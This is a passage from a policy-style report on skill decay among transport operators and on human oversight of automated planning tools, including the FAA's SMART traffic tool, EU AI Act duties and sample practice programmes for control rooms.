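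The project measured people's reactions in a Dutch simulation in which a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller worked together. The workload of both kinds of controller rose because the information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures. Such a mismatch could increase the workload of even fully skilled staff, so the result is not evidence of skill loss. A one-day simulation is also too short to show how much skill staff would lose over a year.

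Signallers have used automatic route setting for decades, so they should be the easiest group to test for lost skill. In an experiment by Balfe and colleagues, six London signallers did worse by hand than with the automation. This does not show that they had lost skill, because setting every route by hand is more work and nobody knew how they would have scored before they began to use the automation. A railway could find out cheaply whether skill fades by keeping the scores from each signaller's first qualification and repeating the same manual exercise every few years.

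None of this research on controllers, signallers and train drivers establishes how much manual skill they have lost. Results from pilots and students suggest that they may lose it, but this is an inference from people doing different work.

### A comparison from medicine

The best-known recent measurement of lost skill under AI is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The doctors had begun to use machine-learned software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared the examinations that the same experienced doctors carried out without AI before and after the software was introduced. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

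Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, set out the criticisms that other doctors have published:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search.
- It included only 19 doctors.
- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

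The study compared earlier examinations with later ones, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. Gan and Gan mention effort as one possibility. A doctor who expects the software to help with most patients may search less hard when it is off, even if they have lost no ability. A randomised trial had found no benefit from this type of software, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would come to depend on it.

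The study's one advantage over the controller survey and the rail report is that it measured how well professionals performed without the machine. Railways and air traffic services could do the same, and improve the rest of the design by using matched tasks and a comparison group that keeps working by hand.

### Skills that automation adds

People can also become more skilled when a machine takes over part of their work. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skill at arithmetic and problem solving. This seems to contradict the result with the tablet and the slide rule, but one likely difference is teaching. Teachers can use calculators to give pupils more problems to think about, while Volz's students typed in the numbers as instructed and moved on.

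How newcomers use a tool may matter as much as whether they use one. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin on people learning to program with an unfamiliar software library. AI help affected how much they learned, and the effect depended on how they used it. A trainee dispatcher who makes her own plan before looking at the program's might learn faster than one who has no program to compare with, while one who only reads the program's plan might never learn to make her own. No dispatchers took part in these studies, so this remains a hypothesis.

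Automation also creates new tasks. Pilots have to program a navigation computer, and dispatchers have to know which conflicts an optimiser leaves out. Dressler and colleagues expect that controllers and drivers will need to learn to interpret live data from the system as railways replace fixed sections of track with ones that move along with the train. Operators would then rely less on what they have learned about a route. This could make a job need more skill overall, even though an old skill becomes less useful.

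New skills can fade as old ones do. Dressler and colleagues point out that a railway may train drivers mainly for automatic operation and then have too few trains equipped for it. Those drivers would spend most of their time driving by hand and could forget how to use the automation.

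## What an operator needs in order to intervene

A dispatcher who has kept all her skills can still be unable to stop a bad plan if the fault does not appear on her screen or the train leaves before she has finished checking. Software makers and transport authorities often answer worries about automated planning by saying that a human decides, which is true whenever a person has to approve the plan, even if that person could not have recognised a bad plan or found a better one.

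In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A person who approves every recommendation and could not spot a bad one would fail this test. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

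To intervene, a transport operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, and have the time to deal with it, the authority to change the plan, and the skill to produce an alternative.

### When one condition is missing

The signallers who restarted the Cambrian lines in October 2017 had the time and means to intervene, but they did not notice the problem. They had most of the night, a printed list of the speed restrictions and the option of keeping trains waiting. Their screen wrongly showed every restriction as in force, so they had no reason to hold the trains.

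When the flight-plan processor stopped in August 2023, NATS's engineers noticed immediately but did not understand why. They had about four hours of stored flight data, and nothing in the published account suggests they lacked the authority to isolate a faulty message. But they did not know that the message switch kept resending the same plan, so they needed the manufacturer's help.

An operator may lack only the time to intervene. For example, a driver might be watching a train drive itself at 200 km/h when he sees a stationary train 500 metres ahead. He understands the danger, knows how to brake and is allowed to do so without asking anyone. At that speed, his train will cover the 500 metres in nine seconds, but it needs about 2.2 km to stop at the braking rate used in the Urda example.

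A bus driver might lack only the authority to intervene. Suppose her new route drops children on the wrong side of a multilane road, as some of Louisville's routes did. She knows a safe stop on the other side and has ten minutes to spare, but her company forbids drivers to change a stop without approval, and the office refuses to give it.

Finally, a crew planner might see on Monday that Friday's roster breaks a pilot's rest limit. She knows why, has four days to fix it, and is allowed to change any roster. But she has only ever approved rosters made by the program, and every repair she tries leaves another flight without a crew.

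Skill decay affects this last condition most directly, but it can also make a problem harder to notice. For example, a pilot who can no longer estimate ground speed may accept a wrong value from a tablet.

How much skill an operator needs depends on what happens if she rejects the plan. A train driver who doubts an order can usually stay where he is. But if a traffic manager rejects a new route for an aircraft already in the air, the aircraft continues on its old route, perhaps into a storm, so she needs an alternative.

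### Sixty recommendations an hour

As a hypothetical example, suppose a program makes 60 recommendations an hour and each takes three minutes to check properly. One person can check only 20 an hour, so two thirds of them go unchecked.

If the program makes $R$ recommendations an hour, each check takes $c$ minutes and $n$ people do nothing but check, the unchecked share is

$$u = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{60\,n}{R\,c}\right)$$

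Two people would leave a third of the recommendations unchecked, and three could just keep up if nobody answered a telephone or took a break. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the program makes an average of 9.6 errors in an eight-hour shift, and a single checker who picks recommendations at random will leave 6.4 of them unexamined. If she has to click to approve each recommendation, the log will record 60 human decisions an hour, including approvals of recommendations she never checked.

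She could instead spend one minute on each recommendation. Twenty full checks find at most a third of the errors, so 60 quick checks are better if each has more than a one-in-three chance of catching an error when there is one. A glance may be enough to spot a closed platform, but not to notice that a driver will be needed elsewhere in ten minutes.

Hourly averages also hide the effect of bursts. If a storm produces ten recommendations at once and each is useful for only ten minutes, the checker finishes three in time, even if the rest of the hour is quiet. With 90 minutes' notice, she could finish all ten in half an hour.

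Earlier warnings therefore help with a burst, but not with a steady stream of 60 an hour, because her backlog would grow by 40 every hour. Forecasts made further ahead also tend to be less certain, so she may have to check some of them again.

### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

In September 2026, the FAA began using a traffic flow management tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which forecasts congestion and recommends routes and departure times. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's June announcement of the contract, describes SMART as an enhancement to a larger system that will support the agency's national command centre. The maker, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract for both, worth about $875 million.

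SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. It uses machine learning to make forecasts, and Davis distinguishes it from generative AI, the kind that writes text, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA. The FAA's public descriptions do not make clear how the software gets from a forecast to a recommended route. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, talks about finding the "most optimal" path for every flight, which suggests that the software uses an optimiser.

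The main users are traffic managers, not controllers. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes the path of a recommendation:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and forward recommendations. According to Davis, their operations centre has staff around the clock.
2. The command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, receives the recommendations and sends them to individual air traffic control facilities.
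3. Managers at each facility decide whether to follow them.
4. Controllers keep the aircraft apart, as before.

At a House hearing on 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford said the agency was validating SMART with airlines to help them choose better routes for the flight plans they submit, MeriTalk reports. Air Space Intelligence also makes Flyways, the routing program that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers tried.

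The FAA started SMART on 21 September with the three large airports around Washington, D.C. It planned a 90-day validation period, but on 10 November, day 50, it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route control centres in the country. Bedford said aviation companies and others had asked to try it on routes outside the capital region.

By then, Ryan reports, the FAA was crediting SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights. The flights saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that one flight from Tampa to Dallas was 42 minutes shorter.

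These figures are hard to judge without knowing what the FAA compared the new routes with. They cover the flights that SMART helped, and leave out any recommendations that staff rejected and any delays that rerouted aircraft caused to other flights. To measure the benefit, the FAA could compare similar days with and without the tool, counting the delay to every flight.

The Washington trial did little to test whether staff could keep up with checking recommendations, so it provides little evidence about how well they would do so after a national expansion. It averaged 3.6 reroutes a day. Staff may have checked many more recommendations than they used, but unless they rejected a very large number, the workload was far below 60 an hour.

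### The lawmakers' objections

Members of Congress objected from the first day. Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend SMART and said he had learned that controllers had not been consulted on its design or trained to use it (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*). He later said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

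On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that frontline safety staff heard about the launch only days ahead, or not at all. They asked which models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during an outage. They also warned that overworked staff are especially prone to automation bias.

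Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk reports that they wanted to know whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also questioned why it had started in some of the country's most congested airspace.

The expansion prompted another letter, sent by 24 House Democrats on 24 November. They wrote that they had received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

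Davis writes that federal officials say they tested in phases, trained employees and made assessments before the expansion. This can be true even if the lawmakers' sources are right. Staff might have received training between September and November, or the FAA might have trained the specialists in Washington but not the people at the facilities that receive their recommendations.

The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, and so could not yet judge the effect on its members, according to KRCU's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Airlines for America, the big carriers' trade association, praised the tool, but the lawmakers quoted airline officials who thought it was not ready to transform operations immediately.

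At the hearing on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark. The 90 days that the FAA originally planned run until 20 December.

### Whether people can overrule SMART

The FAA's main answer to its critics is that SMART runs separately from the equipment in towers and en-route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over the distance between aircraft. If SMART stopped, controllers should still have their radar and radios. This is a good answer to the fear that a faulty program could steer aircraft into each other.

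It is less effective against poor advice. If SMART underestimates a storm and managers accept its route, the aircraft will still arrive in the wrong sector, and controllers will have to handle them. The controllers may keep everyone safe by slowing traffic, but their work will be harder.

Of the five conditions, authority is the best established. Managers at a facility can reject a recommendation, and KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* quotes Buckendorf as saying of the human operators, "they are the decider". But the lawmakers asked whether traffic specialists can override a recommendation that their own managers have already accepted, and whether anyone records it when they do. If the reports of retaliation prove true, staff might also hesitate to use the authority they have. So far these reports are allegations, and they concern retaliation for objecting to the rollout, not for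 rejecting recommendations.

AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Duffy as saying that a controller would learn of a conflict an hour and a half to two hours ahead, instead of 15 minutes. That would be enough time to check a single recommendation properly. But the time available also depends on how many recommendations each person receives, which cannot be inferred from the FAA's claimed savings.

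It is harder to tell whether staff would notice a bad recommendation. Nobody can watch 200 streams of data, so a specialist has to rely on SMART's combined picture or have another source to check it against. Bedford told the hearing that 19 flights had to divert from Reagan National because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He thinks SMART's forecast could have helped planners route the flights around the storm. That is plausible, but SMART's forecasts will sometimes be wrong too, and staff would need another source of weather information to notice. Managers at a local facility may spot errors more easily, because they can see that a runway is closed or that a colleague has gone home ill.

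A recommendation passes through three groups of people, which sounds like a strong safeguard. Suppose that each group catches 60% of bad recommendations, whatever the others do. Then the share that gets through is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.064$$

or about 6%. If the second and third groups approve whatever the first one sends, the share is 40%. The difference depends on whether each group makes its own check, and a list of approvals would not reveal that.

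Staff can see that a route crosses closed airspace without understanding how a machine-learned forecast was produced, but they need to know when the forecasts tend to fail. The lawmakers' question about bad weather and missing data therefore also concerns training. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, says the agency needs a way to verify the output, according to NewsChannel 5.

Competence is probably the smallest worry at present, because SMART is only months old and its users learned to manage traffic without it. This could change if new traffic managers learn only to review its suggestions. The FAA could check whether its staff's skills have declined by testing their manual planning now and repeating the test in a few years.

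All this evidence is about what it takes to catch an error. None of it shows that SMART makes more errors than the planning it supports, or that a bad recommendation has harmed anyone.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. The order came at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and lasted nearly five hours. CNA estimates that 1.5 million passengers had their flights cancelled. Radar and communications had become unstable at 17 critical facilities, and the ground stop was the longest national one since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

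Investigators traced the failure to network equipment, not to SMART, which people had suspected because of the timing. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, after its technician had tried and failed in October. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives Bedford's account of the second attempt. The main fibre-optic line had a fault, unknown to the technician, that kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, and a backup copper line began to flood the network with signals.

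L3Harris, Duffy and Bedford all placed the fault in the network but differed on the details. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Duffy told a Senate panel on 2 December that the contractor had misconfigured the router. Bedford based his account on a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating.

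The FAA ruled out SMART because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Both the agency and Air Space Intelligence, which also denied any connection, have an interest in saying so. L3Harris's statement is stronger evidence because it places the fault in equipment the company was responsible for.

In Bedford's account, the failure is a good example of a person with authority but too little information, although it was neither a scheduling error nor a failure of machine learning. The technician could and did override the router's difficulties without knowing why they had arisen. Duffy said technicians at the site were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems.

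### Legal duties of human oversight

The lawmakers' October letter cites a memorandum from the White House budget office that classifies AI in traffic control and other systems controlling physical transit as high-impact. US agencies must already test such AI before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in this category. Officials who regard SMART purely as a planning tool might argue that it does not control anything.

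European law is more specific about the overseer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use such systems. Together they cover most of the five conditions:

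| Condition | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies |
| Understanding | They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly |
| Time | No minimum, though oversight has to be effective |
| Authority | They must be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system, and their employer must give them the necessary authority |
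| Competence | Their employer must choose people with the necessary competence and training |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But this awareness would not help someone who receives 60 recommendations an hour and can check only 20. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, but the Act does not specify how much checking is enough. It also does not explicitly require an overseer to be able to do the automated task by hand.

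The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, but that entry does not mention rail or air traffic. Software that controls traffic signals could fall under the entry, while a bus-routing program that only saves fuel probably would not.

For trains, aircraft and road vehicles, the Act works mostly through existing safety law. The European Commission has to take the requirements of Article 14 into account when it writes new detailed rules under those laws, but the article does not apply directly to AI that they cover. The oversight duties of a railway that buys a machine-learned dispatching tool may therefore be in railway law, or may not have been written yet.

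The Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. NATS's flight-plan processor and the server on the Cambrian lines both used software of that kind, so Article 14 would probably not have covered either. Their operators still needed the same ability to intervene as the users of a machine-learned system.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as road traffic, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Rules for railways and aviation may follow a different timetable, because the Commission has to write them separately.

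That work has begun in aviation. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, and invited comments until February 2026. It proposes technical specifications for trustworthy machine learning, including human factors, in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, but not more autonomous systems. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation.

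A tool like SMART, which recommends a route and leaves the choice to a person, would most naturally count as assistance. European regulators may soon have to classify a similar tool. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, says Eurocontrol is testing an AI system for air traffic, according to NewsChannel 5. Before classing it as assistance, regulators could ask for a test with deliberately bad recommendations, at the rate expected on a stormy day, and count how many the staff catch.

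## Keeping operators in practice

Staff who catch most of the bad recommendations in such a test may miss them three years later if the tool has done their planning in the meantime. Practice can prevent this, but different kinds of practice train different abilities.

### What each kind of practice trains

The most direct method is to do the live task by hand when traffic is light. A signaller might switch off automatic route setting in part of her area on a Sunday morning and set the routes herself for half an hour. She practises the whole task with real trains and catches up on how the traffic is running. But she learns little about handling a busy junction in the rush hour, when a failure would be hardest to manage.

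A simulator can reproduce rush-hour conditions. The trainer can close a platform, stop the exercise to discuss a mistake and run it again. Everyone can do the same exercise, which makes their scores comparable. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis from medical education, in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

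Surprise failures train people to notice and diagnose a problem. If the trainer announces that route setting will fail at 10:00, the signaller already knows what is wrong and practises only the recovery. A trainer can also test for automation bias by hiding one bad recommendation among 20 good ones.

A dispatcher alone at a simulator cannot practise tasks that need a whole control room. When the automation fails, staff have to stop more traffic from entering and call the neighbouring centres, and everyone has to know which trains have permission to move. In September 2026, controllers in London used a fallback that NATS says they had rehearsed. A drill should also include several trains stopped at once, since experience with single failures may not prepare a controller for a restart like the one at Urda.

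Newcomers have no manual skill to refresh, so they need to learn the task by hand before they get the tool. Passing one test is not enough, since Volz's students did so and still lost much of the method within two weeks. A railway could keep recruits working by hand until their scores have held steady for several weeks.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether briefly taking a task back from the automation makes people better at monitoring it. In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel while automation monitored engine status. They also had to notice when that automation failed.

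In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard by then took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then had ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures over the next 40 minutes of automation. People chosen for poor monitoring might have improved anyway, because a bad score is partly bad luck. But the group in which everyone took manual control also improved, so luck cannot be the whole explanation.

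The improvement was in noticing failures, which is different from being able to do the work. A dispatcher may see at once that her software has stopped and still be unable to put a dozen trains in order. A 90-minute experiment is also too short to show whether practice preserves a skill over months or years.

Doing the engine task may have reminded people what normal readings look like, or the change of task may have broken the monotony. The control groups had no comparable change, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It supports short spells of manual work during a shift as a remedy for complacency, but it does not show that ten minutes now and then would preserve a dispatcher's ability to plan.

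### What the FAA has asked of airlines

The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), issued in January, warned airlines that an analysis of flight data had found more errors in manual flying. It encouraged them to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on passenger flights when workload was low, and noted that pilots on flights with extra crew may get less practice. Airlines did not have to follow its recommendations or those in EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), a European bulletin issued three months later.

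Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines for the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). They found that, three years after the alert, the FAA had not determined whether pilots were getting more opportunities to fly by hand. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time. It had introduced more than 1,550 automated flight procedures, which left pilots fewer opportunities for the practice it was recommending.

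Simulator training has binding requirements. A 2013 rule, which gave airlines until 2019 to comply, added exercises in manual flying. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists them:

- slow flight
- flying with unreliable airspeed readings
- departing and arriving on instruments
- recovering from an upset, when the aircraft has departed from its normal attitude or speed
- preventing and recovering from a stall
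- recovering from a bounced landing

For passenger flights, the 2017 alert still only recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps entire flights. Under the recommendations, the captain would decide when, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless an airline had scientific evidence for the number.

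The captain can choose not to practice on an unsuitable day, but a pilot can also fly by hand very little without breaking a rule. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since the standard minimum height for switching on the autopilot after takeoff is 500 feet, a pilot can meet that requirement with a few minutes of manual flying.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a longer guidance document, is not binding either. It advises that every pilot be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for a whole flight. It warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that their scores may not reflect their real skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones. For example, a pilot might have to fly a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, the display that shows which control movements to make, or guidance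 from air traffic control. The document also links manual flying errors during abnormal events to weaknesses in thinking skills, so practice with the controls will not be enough.

It is unclear whether any of this has improved pilots' flying. Recent practice predicts accuracy in simulator tests, which supports the FAA's general approach. But in 2022 the agency still listed the loss of manual skill as a vulnerability and noted that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports one presenter's impression that pilots increasingly make aircraft oscillate with their own corrections.

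### Rules for other operators

US nuclear power stations have stricter rules on practice, which Gan and Gan describe as of September 2026. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift duties before returning to normal work. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

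European rules require air traffic controllers to work a minimum number of hours to stay qualified at their unit, and to take refresher training that covers abnormal and emergency situations. In the United States, airline dispatchers must take recurrent training and spend at least five hours a year observing flights from the cockpit. British railway companies must make sure that signallers are competent and keep monitoring them.

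These requirements keep people in contact with the work, but a controller can complete the minimum hours with the automation running the whole time. A dispatcher who spends five hours in a cockpit learns about flying but gets no practice in planning a route by hand.

In Europe, EASA has revised its bulletin on manual flying for airline pilots and now refers airlines to the FAA's 2022 guidance. The bulletin's recommendations are still voluntary.

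### How much practice is worth paying for

In the model that Gan and Gan built, detection depends on basic checks that anyone can do, the staff's skill $K$ and the strength $C$ of the automated checker, which is zero when the checker is out of service. If staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + C} - 1.645\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The 0.25 represents the basic checks, and the 1.645 comes from the 5% of false alarms. The formula shows what happens if skill rises from 1 to 2:

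| Checker | Errors detected at skill 1 | Errors detected at skill 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of service ($C=0$) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
| Less informative ($C=2.25$) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| More informative ($C=16$) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

In the simulation, the checker is out of service a fifth of the time. Averaged over the periods when it is working and when it is not, the extra skill therefore raises the number of errors caught in every 100 by about ten with the weaker checker, but by only three with the stronger one, for the same cost.

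Staff keep 85% of their skill from one period to the next. The organisation can replace the rest with training or by leaving some routine work for people to do by hand. The first units of training are cheap, but further units cost more and more, while the cost of practice per unit of skill stays the same. Training is cheaper up to about 0.21 units of skill per period. Maintaining a skill level of $K$ requires $0.15K$ units per period, so routine practice becomes worthwhile only if the organisation wants to keep $K$ above

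$$\frac{0.21}{0.15} \approx 1.4$$

The level of staff skill a transport organisation should aim for depends on its goal. If it only minimises the combined expected cost of errors, practice and training, it will keep no routine practice when it has the best checker. It could instead require staff to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails, which takes a skill level of about 2.5.

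In this simulation, the requirement adds about 15% to the organisation's expected cost with the best checker. Moving from the intermediate checker to the best one still cuts expected cost by 33% with the requirement, compared with 42% without it, so the savings from better software exceed the cost of maintaining the skill needed when it fails.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors will invest less in keeping its operators in practice. With the intermediate checker, staff detect 50% of errors at the start of an outage if their employer bears all the harm, but 23% if it bears only 30%. This matters for air traffic control because airlines and others bore nearly all the cost of the London failure in 2026. It is also an argument for having a regulator set the minimum amount of practice.

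The model's parameters are invented, so it cannot be used to decide how many hours of practice a railway should schedule. It assumes that staff know when the checker has failed, and it leaves out automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem. It covers detecting errors, but a dispatcher also has to make a new plan. It also assumes that better software makes additional human skill less valuable while the software works. If a tool instead gives experts more to interpret, better software could be a reason for more practice.

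### Risk, surprise and staffing

Passengers might reasonably object to staff practising on trains in service. On a railway with working signals, a mistake in manual route setting should cause delay rather than a collision. Delay still matters, because the London signallers in the simulator experiment kept to the timetable less well when they set routes by hand than when they used automatic route setting. A manager can limit the delay by choosing a quiet period and having a colleague ready to switch the automation back on. Staff should practise restarting trains without the protection system only in a simulator, because a wrong order on a real railway could kill people.

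The quietest hours are often a poor time for live practice. Traffic may be lightest at 04:00, but that is also close to when people are least alert. A quiet weekend morning would be safer.

Another objection to simulators is that people who enter one expect something to go wrong, which makes them harder to surprise. Trainers can reduce this problem by varying the timing of failures and running some sessions without one. Simulators can still surprise experienced people, as Casner and colleagues showed when they gave pilots false airspeed readings. The pilots really had to diagnose the problem, even if they did not feel the fear they would have felt in the air.

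Understaffing is harder to answer. If a control room has nobody to cover a desk during training, managers will cancel the training or schedule it as overtime, which adds to fatigue. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Workforce Planning*, argue that transport organisations should plan for skill loss when they decide on staffing and training. Their argument is conceptual and has no data on results, but it suggests that it is sensible to count practice hours as work when calculating how many people to employ. A control room that cannot spare one dispatcher for two hours will also struggle when a failure makes every task take longer. Until it can recruit, the railway may have to run fewer trains during drills.

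### A sample year for a rail control room

The following example programme is for a room with 40 dispatchers, each working 1,800 hours a year. The hours are invented, and no study has tested this combination.

| Activity | How often | Hours per dispatcher per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plan one area by hand in quiet daytime traffic, with the protection system on and a colleague watching | half an hour, twice a month | 12 |
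| Work through a busy period on the simulator, sometimes with an unannounced failure | two hours, every quarter | 8 |
| Rehearse fallback working with the whole shift, including several stopped trains and dictated orders | three hours, twice a year | 6 |
| Look for planted errors in a training copy of the software | 15 minutes, every month | 3 |
| Take an unaided planning test | two hours, once a year | 2 |

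The 12 hours of live practice are part of normal duty, but the 12 hours each dispatcher spends watching a colleague and the 19 hours of simulator work, drills and tests are extra. That adds 31 hours per person. For 40 people, the total is 1,240 hours, or about 0.7 of a full-time post, plus the trainers' time.

Recruits would plan by hand until their scores were steady, and only then use the software. A dispatcher who missed two quarters of practice would work a supervised shift before working alone again, much as reactor operators do.

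The annual test would include 20 finished plans, ten sound and ten faulty, and the railway would count both missed errors and false alarms. Twenty plans are too few to judge one dispatcher's decline, but 40 dispatchers would make 800 decisions, enough to show a substantial change in the group. The railway would add practice at finding errors if dispatchers missed more of them than the year before on equally difficult plans, and would add manual planning if they found the errors but took longer to produce a workable plan.

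## Designing scheduling tools that people can check and correct

A dispatcher who practises every month can still miss a bad plan if her screen doesn't show the wrong figure behind it, and she can do little about the plan if she can't change it in the software. Designers can help by showing dispatchers the data behind each plan and letting them edit it.

### Checking the data and setting one bad item aside

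A plausibility check tests data before the software plans with them. A range check flags a bus run entered as 4 minutes when no bus has ever finished it in less than 31. A consistency check compares two entries, so it can flag a flight listed as leaving UK airspace before entering it. A completeness check looks for anything missing, and in Louisville it would have found the two schools without buses, provided the program took its list of schools from a different file than the routing file.

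People easily overlook what is missing. In 2008, after resignalling work at Milton Keynes, a driver waiting to leave the station saw his signal briefly turn green while a train was visible in the section ahead. According to Rail Engineer, the design left out some of the data for neighbouring interlockings, and the designer, the design checker and the tester all missed the omission. Although this fault was in a protection system rather than a schedule, a gap in a roster is no easier to see.

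Checks also flag good data. Suppose 20 of 10,000 entries are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the right ones. Staff get about 118 warnings, of which 18 identify actual errors. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about six hours. Planners working months ahead have time for that, but a dispatcher doesn't, so checks on live data need to raise fewer false alarms.

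The software also needs a sensible response when a check fails. In the UK failure of 2023, the flight-plan processor misread a valid flight plan as an impossible route and then stopped all processing. NATS wrote in its report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that it would have been better to "identify and remove the message". According to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, NATS's first remedy was a filter in the message switch, which its engineers could add without the manufacturer. Such a filter blocks a known fault, but to contain unknown ones, the processor has to set aside any plan it cannot handle, flag that plan to staff, and continue with the next.

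A threshold would largely answer NATS's objection that the program could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty. If 800 plans arrive in a busy hour and staff can enter 60 by hand, the processor could set aside up to 7.5% of them. An alarm at 2%, or 16 plans an hour, would leave time to investigate. If the share kept rising, the fault would probably be in the software or the data feed, and stopping the processor would make more sense.

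### Putting slack where it helps

The invented bus in an earlier section was late less often when its schedule had slack, but slack is expensive, so planners have to decide where to put it. Suppose that a train arrives on time on 60% of days, 8 minutes late on 30% and 20 minutes late on 10%, and then leaves on its next run. (These figures are also invented.)

| Slack before the next run | Delay after an arrival 8 minutes late | Delay after an arrival 20 minutes late | Average delay |
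|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 8 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

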